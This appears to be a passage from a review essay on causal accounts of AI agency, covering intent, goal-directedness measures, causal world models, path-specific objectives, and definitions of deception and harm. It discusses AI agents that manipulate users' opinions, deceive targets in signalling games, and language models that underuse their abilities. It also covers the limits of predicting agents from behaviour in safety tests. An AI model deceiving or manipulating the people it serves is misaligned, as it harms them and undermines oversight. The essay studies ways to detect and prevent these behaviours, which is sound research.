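A harder case has no such control. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make C-4, since it stopped helping once that outcome was certain. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. This would resemble a philosophers' example in which Louis, driving to murder his uncle, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but did not intend to kill the pedestrian. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have understood the instructions all along, and the word "C-4" made it give more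 weight to avoiding harm. In that case the original help may have been intentional. A prompt that named C-4 without claiming any knowledge would show whether the name alone causes the refusal, but not which explanation is right.

### How strongly does a system pursue a goal?

Both of these tests give yes-or-no answers, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a graded measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a utility U than by guessing at random.

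The prediction has to allow for imperfect agents. For each level of expected utility, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random policy that reaches that level, so that they assume nothing else about the agent. For one decision with n options, this policy is

π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β E[U | d′, s])

where s is what the agent observes. The number β expresses how reliably the agent picks the better option: 0 gives random choice and infinity gives perfect choice. The measure uses whichever β predicts best:

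MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[log π_β(D | S) − log(1/n)]

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Its utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best fit is β = log 2, which gives odds of 2 to ½, or a probability of 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log ½ = −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. Doubling the utility doesn't change the score, and a system that cannot affect the utility gets a score of 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because its behaviour is equally predictable.

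If the utility is unknown, the measure takes the highest score across a class of utilities. MacDermott and colleagues tested the known-utility and unknown-utility versions in a 4-by-10 grid world with a cliff. Both scores fell towards zero as they made more of the agent's moves random. When they enlarged the goal area, the optimal policy's score for the true reward fell, because many policies do well on an easy task and success is therefore weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing the reward. The score for the best-fitting utility stayed higher because the agent headed for the nearest goal squares, as it would if only those squares were rewarded.

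The score describes an agent's behaviour only in the situations tested. In the standard T-shaped mazes of Déletang and colleagues, both agents went to the pill with probability 0.996. If we treat the choice of arm as one decision and assume the left- and right-hand mazes are alike, both score about 0.67 for wanting the pill. When the researchers moved the pill independently of the floor, agent A's probability of going to it fell to 0.536, which gives a score of about 0.003, while agent B's score stayed at about 0.67. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* might separate true goals from spurious ones.

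### Unable or unwilling?

A low score on any such measure has two possible causes. The agent may not be trying, or it may be trying and failing. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring a model's abilities on small tasks and then asking whether it uses them in a larger one. Their measure is

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_full] − E[R_random])

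Here R_π is the model's result, R_random is the result of random choices, and R_full is the result the model would get if it used its abilities fully. A weak model can therefore score 1 on a task it does badly.

All the tasks use simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. Measuring a block gives its height plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10%, and a model can measure any number of times.

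| Task | What the model must do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest possible two-block tower from blocks of unknown height | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random errors and distracting text | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
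| Combined | Do all this with unknown heights | All of the above |

For the first task, Everitt and colleagues record the errors a model makes when it only has to estimate a block's height. They add errors of that size to the true heights, pick the two blocks that then look tallest, and average the resulting tower heights over 10,000 simulations. In an invented example, towers built from random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, and the model's measured ability would produce towers of 17 cm. If the model actually builds towers of 16.4 cm, its score is (16.4 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.7.

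They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each 30 times on every task with three, four and five blocks. No model was clearly fully goal-directed on information gathering or on the combined task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with shortfalls within the margin of error. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when the estimate was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without taking them. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, although no block could be that large.

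Other results also showed a difference between ability and goal-directedness. Two of the GPT-4 models were almost perfect at building a given arrangement, but did no better than the others when building was part of a larger task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed far below what its abilities would allow.

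It is less certain whether this amounts to unwillingness. A model might not see how the small tasks fit together, though judging by the logs, the models nearly always did. Long inputs did not explain the drop. But developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish quickly, so a model that stops measuring could be pursuing another goal effectively. Everitt and colleagues accept that they measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. They also left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies, so the results provide little evidence about current systems.

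*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also treats capability as a confounder, since an agent that keeps failing may simply lack the skill. It tests the agent's capabilities first and then changes its environment. The agent was sensitive to task difficulty and to irrelevant cues that looked like goals, but coped with changes that left the difficulty the same. The study also tests whether information about the goal can be recovered from the agent's internal activations before and after it reasons. This could help distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour, although information can be present in a network without guiding what it does.

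### Many utilities fit the same behaviour

A utility of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a classical result about inferring rewards from behaviour. Nonzero utilities can be ambiguous too. The mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time might value cheese at +1 and usually choose the option it prefers (β = log 2), or value it at −1 and usually choose the option it likes less (β = −log 2). Both descriptions predict exactly the same choices.

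Interventions can rule out some candidate utility functions, but ruling out others requires assumptions. For example, a mouse that changes sides whenever the cheese moves could still have a utility function that is zero everywhere, since it would lose nothing by changing. Kenton and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that an indifferent agent always picks the same decision rule. Ward and colleagues make a similar assumption when they equate their two definitions. Under MEG, a zero utility function predicts random choice, so it scores 0.

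One can also invent a utility that rewards a system for doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues deal with this by measuring goals over variables that exclude the system's own actions. They note that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text output would not be very informative.

These replies seem good enough to reject the trivial explanations, but they do not identify a unique utility. The procedure in *Discovering Agents* finds which variable the agent cares about, but not how much it values each outcome. Experiments also cannot distinguish two utilities that lead to the same actions in every environment tested, even if they would produce very different behaviour elsewhere. This is a serious limitation for safety testing, where untested situations are often the main worry.

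### Does agency depend on the observer?

Abel and colleagues object more generally that whether a system is an agent depends on prior choices by the observer, which they together call a reference frame. On the account they adopt, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to reach it. They argue that each of these properties depends on such a choice. For example, an observer could draw the boundary of a learning system around its whole neural network or only the last few layers. An observer could also say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so.

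Kenton and colleagues had already accepted part of this, namely that their labels depend on which variables are in the model. If we leave the cheese out of the mouse example, the procedure labels the mouse's position as something the mouse values for its own sake. They also discuss a learning system in which an "actor" chooses actions based on the rewards that a "critic" has learned to predict. The detailed diagram has two agents, while a coarser one has a single agent with an incentive to influence the reward. Both are accurate, but a third diagram, which treats only the critic as an agent, wrongly suggests that the system has no such incentive.

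Some answers are better than others, even though they depend on the choice of frame. Once we have fixed the variables and the boundary, the experiments have definite results, and a diagram can predict them incorrectly. The purpose of the analysis often determines the boundary. Someone deciding whether to deploy a frozen policy needs to know how that policy behaves, while someone deciding whether to retrain it needs to include the training process. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong when there is a purpose to guide it. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to future work. They do suggest that we could choose between frames by their predictive or explanatory power.

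## Must a capable agent know what causes what?

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that copes well with enough changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

Richens and Everitt call such a change a distributional shift. Their example is a medical assistant trained on records of symptoms, treatments and diseases. The people in the records take painkillers when they feel ill, so taking painkillers is a sign of disease. A new user takes them constantly because a doctor prescribed them for recurring headaches. The process that determines who takes painkillers has changed, and the assistant will give bad advice if it still treats taking them as the same sign of disease.

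The theorem represents shifts as interventions. A "local" intervention changes a variable in a way that depends only on that variable's value, for instance by fixing it, adding 3 to it or swapping yes and no. A mixture carries out one intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent's regret is the expected utility of the best policy in the shifted environment minus that of the agent's own policy.

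Suppose an agent is told which mixture of local interventions has shifted its environment and, without retraining, keeps its regret to at most δ for every such mixture. Then its policies determine an approximate causal model (a graph with probabilities) of all the variables upstream of its utility. The model is exact if δ = 0, and for small δ its error grows in proportion to δ. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

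The theorem has two main conditions. First, there must be no single decision that is best in all circumstances, because the agent would then have nothing to learn. Second, the decision must not change anything in the environment that affects the utility, a condition that a diagnosis meets but most actions do not. Even when both conditions hold, the result covers only "almost all" environments. It excludes, for example, environments where a variable changes only how widely an outcome varies and the agent cares only about the average.

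### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof finds the point at which the agent's decision changes. In this invented example, an agent predicts each day whether a server will overheat, and scores 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. It sees neither the fan nor the temperature. The fan is broken on 20% of days. The server overheats with probability 0.8 if the fan is broken and 0.1 if it works, so it overheats on 24% of days overall. An observer knows how the agent is scored but none of these probabilities.

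The observer first breaks the fan, and an optimal agent predicts overheating. This shows only that the probability of overheating is above one half. To find the exact probability, the observer mixes two interventions. With probability q, the observer only breaks the fan. Otherwise, the observer also keeps the server cool. The server then overheats with probability 0.8q, so the agent predicts overheating only when q is above 0.625. The observer tries many values of q, sees the agent's prediction switch at 0.625, and calculates 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

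The same method works for the other two probabilities.

- With the fan fixed, the observer mixes in days on which someone forces the server to overheat. The probability of overheating is 1 − 0.9q, the agent switches at q = 0.556, and the observer calculates 1 − 0.5/0.556 = 0.1.
- With the fan left alone, the switch comes at q = 0.658, which gives an overall probability of 0.24. If the fan is broken on a fraction r of days, then 0.8r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.24, so r = 0.2.

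Breaking the fan changes the probability of overheating, so the graph has an arrow from fan to overheating. The general proof repeats these steps, starting at the utility and working back through its causes, then their causes.

An agent with the wrong graph would do badly under at least one shift. Suppose it had learned the right frequencies but believed that overheating breaks fans. After someone broke the fan, it would still expect overheating on 24% of days, so it would predict no overheating and be right 20% of the time instead of 80%, a regret of 0.6.

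An imperfect agent may not switch at exactly the optimal point, which makes the observer's estimates less precise. An agent with regret of up to 0.1 could switch anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69, so the observer's estimate of the 0.8 could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89. If a broken fan raised the risk only from 0.10 to 0.12, the observer would be unable to detect the effect, and the recovered graph might lack the arrow. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables, measuring how errors in the graph and the probabilities depended on regret.

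### What kind of knowledge this is

"Learned a causal model" here means that someone could work out the model from the agent's choices. The theorem does not show that the agent contains anything resembling a graph or reasons with one. In principle, an enormous table listing the best decision for every shift would satisfy the theorem.

The recovered model can be used to answer questions about interventions, but the theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues also implies that this is generally not enough to answer counterfactual questions. Richens and Everitt suggest that models recovered from agents could support formal definitions of harm and intent. Several of those definitions are counterfactual, so applying them would require further assumptions.

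The most practical consequence is that no training method can guarantee low regret under all shifts if the training data don't show which of two variables causes the other. A log of fans and temperatures is usually not enough to show this, but records of what happened when engineers broke or repaired fans could be.

### Decisions that change the environment

The condition that decisions do not affect the environment excludes most of what people call agents. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, gives the example of a sprinkler controller rewarded for a moist lawn and penalised for wasting water. Its decision affects its utility by changing the lawn's moisture, which makes the task "mediated". *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes the traffic around it.

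Richens and Everitt expected that the condition only simplified their proofs. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove the result without it. They also give an algorithm that recovers the model by querying an optimal policy oracle, which supplies the best policy for any given shift. They extend the approach to sequential tasks and to environments with several agents. Under some conditions, one robust agent is enough to recover the whole causal model and work out the best policies for the other agents.

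This removes the most obvious objection to the 2024 theorem. The remaining objection is that the theorem requires the agent to cope with interventions on every relevant variable, and few real systems have faced anything close to that range.

### New goals in the same environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) examines what an agent must know to pursue many goals in an environment that stays the same. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the agent sees the state fully. A world model here is an estimate of P, the fixed probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

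A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into sequences, and sequences can be joined by "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth n is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

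To extract P, an observer gives the agent an either-or goal. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens with probability 0.3. It must push the door ten times, returning to the same position before each push. It must also commit to one of two outcomes, that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times, and it succeeds if that outcome occurs. Its actions reveal which one it chose. For r = 2, the probability that the door opens at most r times is 0.38, so an optimal robot chooses "more than". For r = 3, the probability is 0.65, and the robot switches to "at most". An observer who sees the switch at r = 3 can conclude that the door opens with probability between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 pushes, the range would shrink to between 0.296 and 0.306.

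For agents that sometimes fail, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.3, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.10, and raising n to 201 halves it. With δ = 0.9, it is about 0.10 when n is 451. So even an agent that usually fails must know its environment well if its success rate stays the same on very long goals.

The bound is much weaker for rare events. If P = 0.01, with n = 51 and δ = 0.1 as before, the possible error is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent might have learned nothing about that event. This is unfortunate for safety, where rare events can matter most. For agents that care only about the next step, the researchers prove that no extraction is possible, because such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach the goal, but not how likely that action is to reach it.

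They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, the trained agent failed some goals completely, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The average error was still low and fell roughly as 1/√n as the agent learned to handle deeper goals. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one kind of small environment.

Pursuing new goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments. An agent could know exactly how each action changes the fan and the temperature together without knowing which of the two affects the other at a given moment. It needs to know the direction of that effect only if it must adapt to changes in the environment.

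### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

The first of these theorems assumes that the observer sees the agent's policy under every shift. Most observers see far fewer shifts, so the theorems don't guarantee that we can predict what a capable agent will do next by watching it for long enough. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out what an observer can infer from behaviour in one environment.

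The assumptions are generous. The agent maximises expected utility according to its own causal model, that model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the original environment, and the observer knows those effects and the agent's utility, which is on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure is at a certain level in 40% of patients. All of those patients do well on treatment 1, and half do well on treatment 0. Which treatment will the AI choose for patients who also take a second drug that fixes blood pressure at that level?

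For the 40% who would have had that blood pressure anyway, past results still apply. For the other 60%, the AI might believe anything about how they would respond once the drug changed their blood pressure. So it could expect treatment 1 to succeed in anywhere from 40% to 100% of cases, and treatment 0 in anywhere from 20% to 80%. Its estimate of treatment 1's advantage could then be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so we can't tell which treatment it will choose.

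In general, if an intervention fixes Z at z and the agent has no other information about the case, we can rule out decision d* when some other decision d satisfies

E_d[U | z] P_d(z) > E_d*[U | z] P_d*(z) + 1 − P_d*(z)

The subscripts show which decision produced the data. The left side is the worst the agent could expect from d, and the right side is the best it could expect from d*. If the inequality fails for every alternative, some model consistent with everything observed makes d* the best choice. In the medical example, with the same success rates, we could rule out treatment 0 if more than two thirds of the original patients had that blood pressure.

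The other results show how much depends on what the observer knows.

- Watching the agent in several environments narrows the range.
- If the agent learns that something has changed but not how, past behaviour rules out nothing.
- If the agent has learned a different utility from the observed one, nothing follows unless the observer can say how closely the two are related.
- Behaviour can never show whether the agent believes its decisions are counterfactually fair. A belief that a person's group makes no difference to the outcome is consistent with any data.

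The bounds seem to me a fair warning about safety tests, because they often leave both answers possible even under assumptions that favour the observer. They are worst cases, though, and extra knowledge, such as where hidden common causes can and can't be, tightens them.

### Language-model agents

These results are hard to apply to language-model agents, whose competence is uneven. Such an agent may fix a difficult bug and then fail at a simple task. The 2025 theorem assumes one failure rate, δ, for all goals up to a given depth. If the agent always fails on even one of those goals, δ is 1 and the theorem gives no bound.

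The proof itself only requires the agent to be competent at a small set of either-or goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) notes that general agents perform unevenly, and gives guarantees for one transition at a time. For each transition, it uses goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition's probability. An agent that does well on those goals must know that probability, even if it gets other things wrong. This kind of claim seems more realistic for language models, but it also means that an agent's skill at writing code is not evidence that it knows, say, how users will react.

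Language-model agents also rarely see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims the same result for partially observed environments, which the 2025 theorem doesn't cover.

None of the work reviewed here reports extracting a causal or world model from a language model's policy. The nearest evidence is an experiment, cited by Richens and Everitt, on a small language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model's activations encoded the state of the board, and when researchers changed the encoded board, the predicted moves changed to match. This shows that the model represents the current state, whereas the theorems concern how states change.

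Extraction from a policy works without access to the agent's weights, but it is hard to scale. Even the 20-state environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities, each requiring several questions, and nobody could list the states of a web browser. An extracted model also describes the true environment, because the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in it. To recover what a less successful agent believes, Richens and colleagues would instead assume that it acts nearly optimally according to its own model, which is hard to check. Ceriscioli lists scalable algorithms and the beliefs of suboptimal agents as future work.

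## Can an agent be trained not to manipulate, deceive or harm?

Developers usually stop an agent from doing something by penalising it, but to penalise a recommender for shifting its users' opinions, they would have to write down which opinions users ought to have. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose instead training the agent so that it gains nothing by changing users' opinions.

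They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A reward may be hard to specify because people disagree about which political views are better, or think it wrong to rank them. Another possible reason is that the law forbids deliberate influence, as it can with market prices. A reward may also be hard to specify if the delicate part is the program that computes it, because an agent that changes the program can also remove the penalty for changing it.

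### Rewarding only part of an action's effect

A path-specific effect is the part of an action's effect that travels along chosen arrows of the causal graph. To calculate it, we compare the action a with a default action ā. The chosen arrows transmit the effect of a, and all other arrows carry the values they would have carried under ā. A path-specific objective trains the agent to maximise this effect. If Z stands for the delicate variables, the agent maximises, up to a constant,

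E[U_{a, Z_ā}]

This is a nested counterfactual: the expected utility if the agent does a but Z turns out as it would have under ā.

In the recommender example, opinion is delicate and the default is a neutral post. Ordinary training favours the polarising post, which gets 0.70 clicks against 0.52 for the neutral post. The path-specific objective instead uses the 0.45 clicks calculated earlier for the polarising post, so it favours the neutral one. The polarising post's overall gain of 0.18 clicks combines a loss of 0.07 from the post itself with a gain of 0.25 through opinion, and the path-specific objective counts only the loss.

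The result depends on the default. If opinions are extreme with probability e under the default, a neutral post scores 0.5 + 0.2e and a polarising one scores 0.4 + 0.5e. The polarising post scores higher whenever e is above one third. A default that picks between the two posts at random gives e = 0.35, just above that threshold, so the recommender polarises its users again.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to work out what would have happened to the delicate state by default. The most principled is to simulate a policy that people trust. If that is impossible, designers can use a rule for how the state usually develops, or hold it at its present value. Several earlier proposals are versions of these methods. For example, training a recommender on a frozen model of its users' preferences amounts to holding the delicate state at its present value.

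With more than one time step, ordinary experiments generally cannot measure these effects. Suppose a recommendation changes how often a user visits the site, and visits affect both later clicks and later opinions. Calculating the objective requires letting clicks respond to the new number of visits while opinions respond to the old number. No real user can make both numbers of visits at once, but a simulator can calculate the outcome.

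### Less incentive, but still some drift

The first experiment is a toy problem with three possible actions, in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent takes the short path and pushes the person in. The agent takes the long path instead when the person's position is marked as delicate and held fixed in the objective.

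The agent still responds to the person's real position. When 10% of its moves were random, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short path. Its average reward rose to 1.43.

The second experiment simulates a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click become more loyal, and all users become more interested in whatever the system shows them. The researchers marked preferences, but not loyalty, as delicate, since they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. Over 100 runs, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time.

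Preferences still drifted, though, and did so somewhat even when the recommendations were random, so removing the incentive to change preferences does not stop them from changing. In the invented recommender, suppose users with mild opinions clicked on polarising posts with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4. The path-specific score of a polarising post would be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the recommender would choose it for its own appeal and still make 60% of users extreme.

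The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but survives clumsy handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people are influenced from many directions, but acknowledge that stability is hard to prove. Opinions in the invented recommender are not stable.

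The paper treats an agent as intentionally influencing something if the agent has an instrumental control incentive on it and does influence it. On this view, manipulation is intentional influence on a delicate state, though the paper gives no separate formal definition of manipulation. This account is easy to apply to a graph, but the designer must still decide which states are delicate, which is a moral question.

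### Deception

The causal definition of deception comes from *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, by Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it as three conditions. An agent S deceives an agent T about a statement φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

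S intends to cause T's decision, roughly in Ward and colleagues' sense, if S would have been willing to choose another policy had that decision been guaranteed anyway. Belief also depends on behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false.

The definition works well in a simple war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It either defends or retreats, and a target sees this move but not the signaller's strength. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points if the target doesn't attack. It also gets 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

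In equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only after a retreat. A weak signaller scores 2 by defending and 1 by retreating. When it defends, the target holds back. The target would also hold back if it saw that the signaller was strong, but would attack if it saw that the signaller was weak, so it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller intends the target to hold back, because it would retreat and score 3 if the target were guaranteed to hold back anyway. The signaller also does not believe that it is strong, since it acts the same way whether it is strong or weak. This meets all three conditions for deception. A strong signaller also defends, but it deceives no one because the target's belief is then true.

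The definition is less convincing when S did not cause the false belief. Suppose a sales program recommends a raincoat to get a customer to buy it. The customer already believes, wrongly, that it will rain tomorrow, and would not buy the coat otherwise. The program has no belief about the weather. This case meets the three conditions, so it counts as deception, although the program did nothing to make the customer expect rain. The definition also misses lies that don't affect what the target does. If the target in the war game had no means of attacking, it could not have a belief about the signaller's strength in this sense, so nobody could deceive it about that.

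Other definitions of deception do not depend on what the deceiver believes. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines it as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) bases its formal definition on signalling theory, which biologists use to study deception in animals. A definition like Park's is easier to apply to language models, whose beliefs are hard to establish, but it could also cover a system that spreads a false claim it believes because doing so is rewarded.

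Sahbane and colleagues tested two remedies, using a minimal form of reinforcement learning. The first is a path-specific objective that removes the arrow from the signaller's move to the target's decision during training. The signaller can then earn only the point for a suitable move, so it learns to retreat when weak. By the payoffs above, honesty lowers its average payoff only slightly, from 2.9 to 2.8.

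In the second game, the signaller knows a number from 0 to 2 and scores when the target bets on that number. In 10% of games, it scores more if the target bets on a particular wrong number. The signaller can only score by influencing the target, so it learns nothing when the arrow is removed. The path-specific objective therefore prevents honest communication as well as deception.

The other remedy, called shielding, starts from a policy known to be honest and replaces it with a better one only if a check of every possible situation finds no deception. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games. But it requires an honest policy to start from, and checking every situation is feasible only in tiny games. The target's policy was fixed in both games, so the experiments did not test what happens when the target learns to be suspicious.

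### Harm

Harm, like deception, depends on more than the final outcome. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both lead to an 80% recovery rate, since half of the patients that treatment 1 doesn't cure recover anyway. But doctors prefer treatment 1 because it doesn't kill anyone.

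To measure the difference, the researchers compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action ā. If the agent did a and the outcome was y, the harm is

h(a, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) · max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)}

Here y* ranges over the outcomes that might have occurred under the default. Only outcomes that would have been better count as harm. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, and the default is no treatment, the averages are:

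| | Recovery rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |

Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments, which equals the improvement in the recovery rate over no treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that this equality always holds, so an agent that maximises expected utility will accept more harm for an equal increase in benefit. They propose subtracting λ times the harm from the utility. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

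Penalising harm is different from penalising risk. In another example, an assistant manages an investment whose return averages $100 with a standard deviation of $100. The assistant could add a guaranteed $10 to the return, but it never does so if it penalises variance. If the penalty is high enough, it cancels the investment and returns the original $80, because it cannot distinguish losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway. An assistant that penalises harm never reduces the expected return.

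The researchers also fitted the method to trial data on the drug aripiprazole, measuring harm against a zero dose. With λ = 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. A lower dose could reduce harm by 90% while losing 2% of the drug's effect. These figures rely on a model of how the same patient would have responded to different doses.

The most general theorem by Richens and colleagues concerns "factual" objectives, which score only the action, the circumstances and the outcome. For every such objective, they prove that some change in the effects of the actions would lead the agent to choose a harmful one even after retraining, provided that the user's utility depends enough on outcomes. For example, suppose a designer gives deaths after treatment 2 an extra penalty, so that the agent picks treatment 1. The treatments then change, so that treatment 1 cures 80% of patients and kills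 20%, while treatment 2 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. The recovery rates are the same as before, so the retrained agent still picks treatment 1, although this is now the treatment that kills.

An agent that penalises harm avoids this mistake only if it knows that the treatments have changed in this way, which the trial data would not show. Recovery rates of 0.5 without treatment and 0.8 with it are consistent with an expected harm anywhere from 0 to 0.2. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) notes that data determine the probability of counterfactual harm only in special cases. So the theorem shows that avoiding harm requires causal knowledge, but an agent must still get that knowledge from somewhere.

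### Harm compared with what?

The size of the harm also depends on the default. Suppose a doctor should have given treatment 1 but gave nothing, and the patient died. The harm is zero if the default is no treatment, but 0.6 if the default is treatment 1, which would have saved 60% of such patients. Richens and colleagues accept this and expect the default to be specified, just as a drug trial has to specify its comparison treatment. They would use no treatment as the default for a passing stranger, who had no duty to treat the patient.

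Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that if harm is measured against a default action, an agent who takes that action can never do harm. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction, the doctor has surely harmed the patient, even though the guideline treatment is the obvious default. Richens and colleagues reply that the example concerns the harm done by the treatment itself, so the comparison should be with no treatment.

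Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse than both the default and some outcome that another action could have led to. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where the default is a tip, but not in countries where nobody expects one. To test whether an action caused an outcome, they allow some facts to stay as they actually were while the action changes. This handles cases in which one threat pre-empts another, such as when a thief robs someone moments before a second thief would have. The victim would have lost the money either way, but if we hold fixed that the second thief took nothing, the first thief caused the loss.

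They apply this to a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead and has no time to hand over control under its ten-second rule. It steers into a safety fence, injuring the driver, Bob (utility 0.5). Doing nothing would have injured him more severely (utility 0), and the default is that he is unhurt (utility 1). The car has harmed Bob but not "strictly" harmed him, because its only alternative was worse. Bob claims that he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and an alert counts as an available action, the car strictly harmed him. If harm is instead measured against a default action, the disagreement is about which action is the default. Steering into the fence does no harm compared with doing nothing, but a harm of 0.5 compared with alerting Bob.

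Holding facts fixed can also produce odd results. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who does not try to rescue a drowning soldier. The soldier would die either way, because one enemy sharpshooter would have shot him if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer did not. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the rival definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier. Richens and colleagues' own definition handles pre-emption by measuring harm only along chosen paths. Beckers and colleagues fairly object that this lets the modeller choose paths that produce the desired answer.

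A more recent objection concerns choices among several options. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, invent three options for tuberculosis:

- With no treatment, one sixth of patients die and the rest keep a latent infection.
- With strong antibiotics, half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis and half recover with side effects.
- With weak antibiotics, five sixths develop a milder form of drug resistance and one sixth recover without side effects.

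Strong antibiotics do better than no treatment for at least half of patients, and weak antibiotics do better than strong ones for at least half. But weak antibiotics do worse than no treatment for at least two thirds. A doctor who switches whenever a new option is at least as likely to help as to harm could therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than with no treatment.

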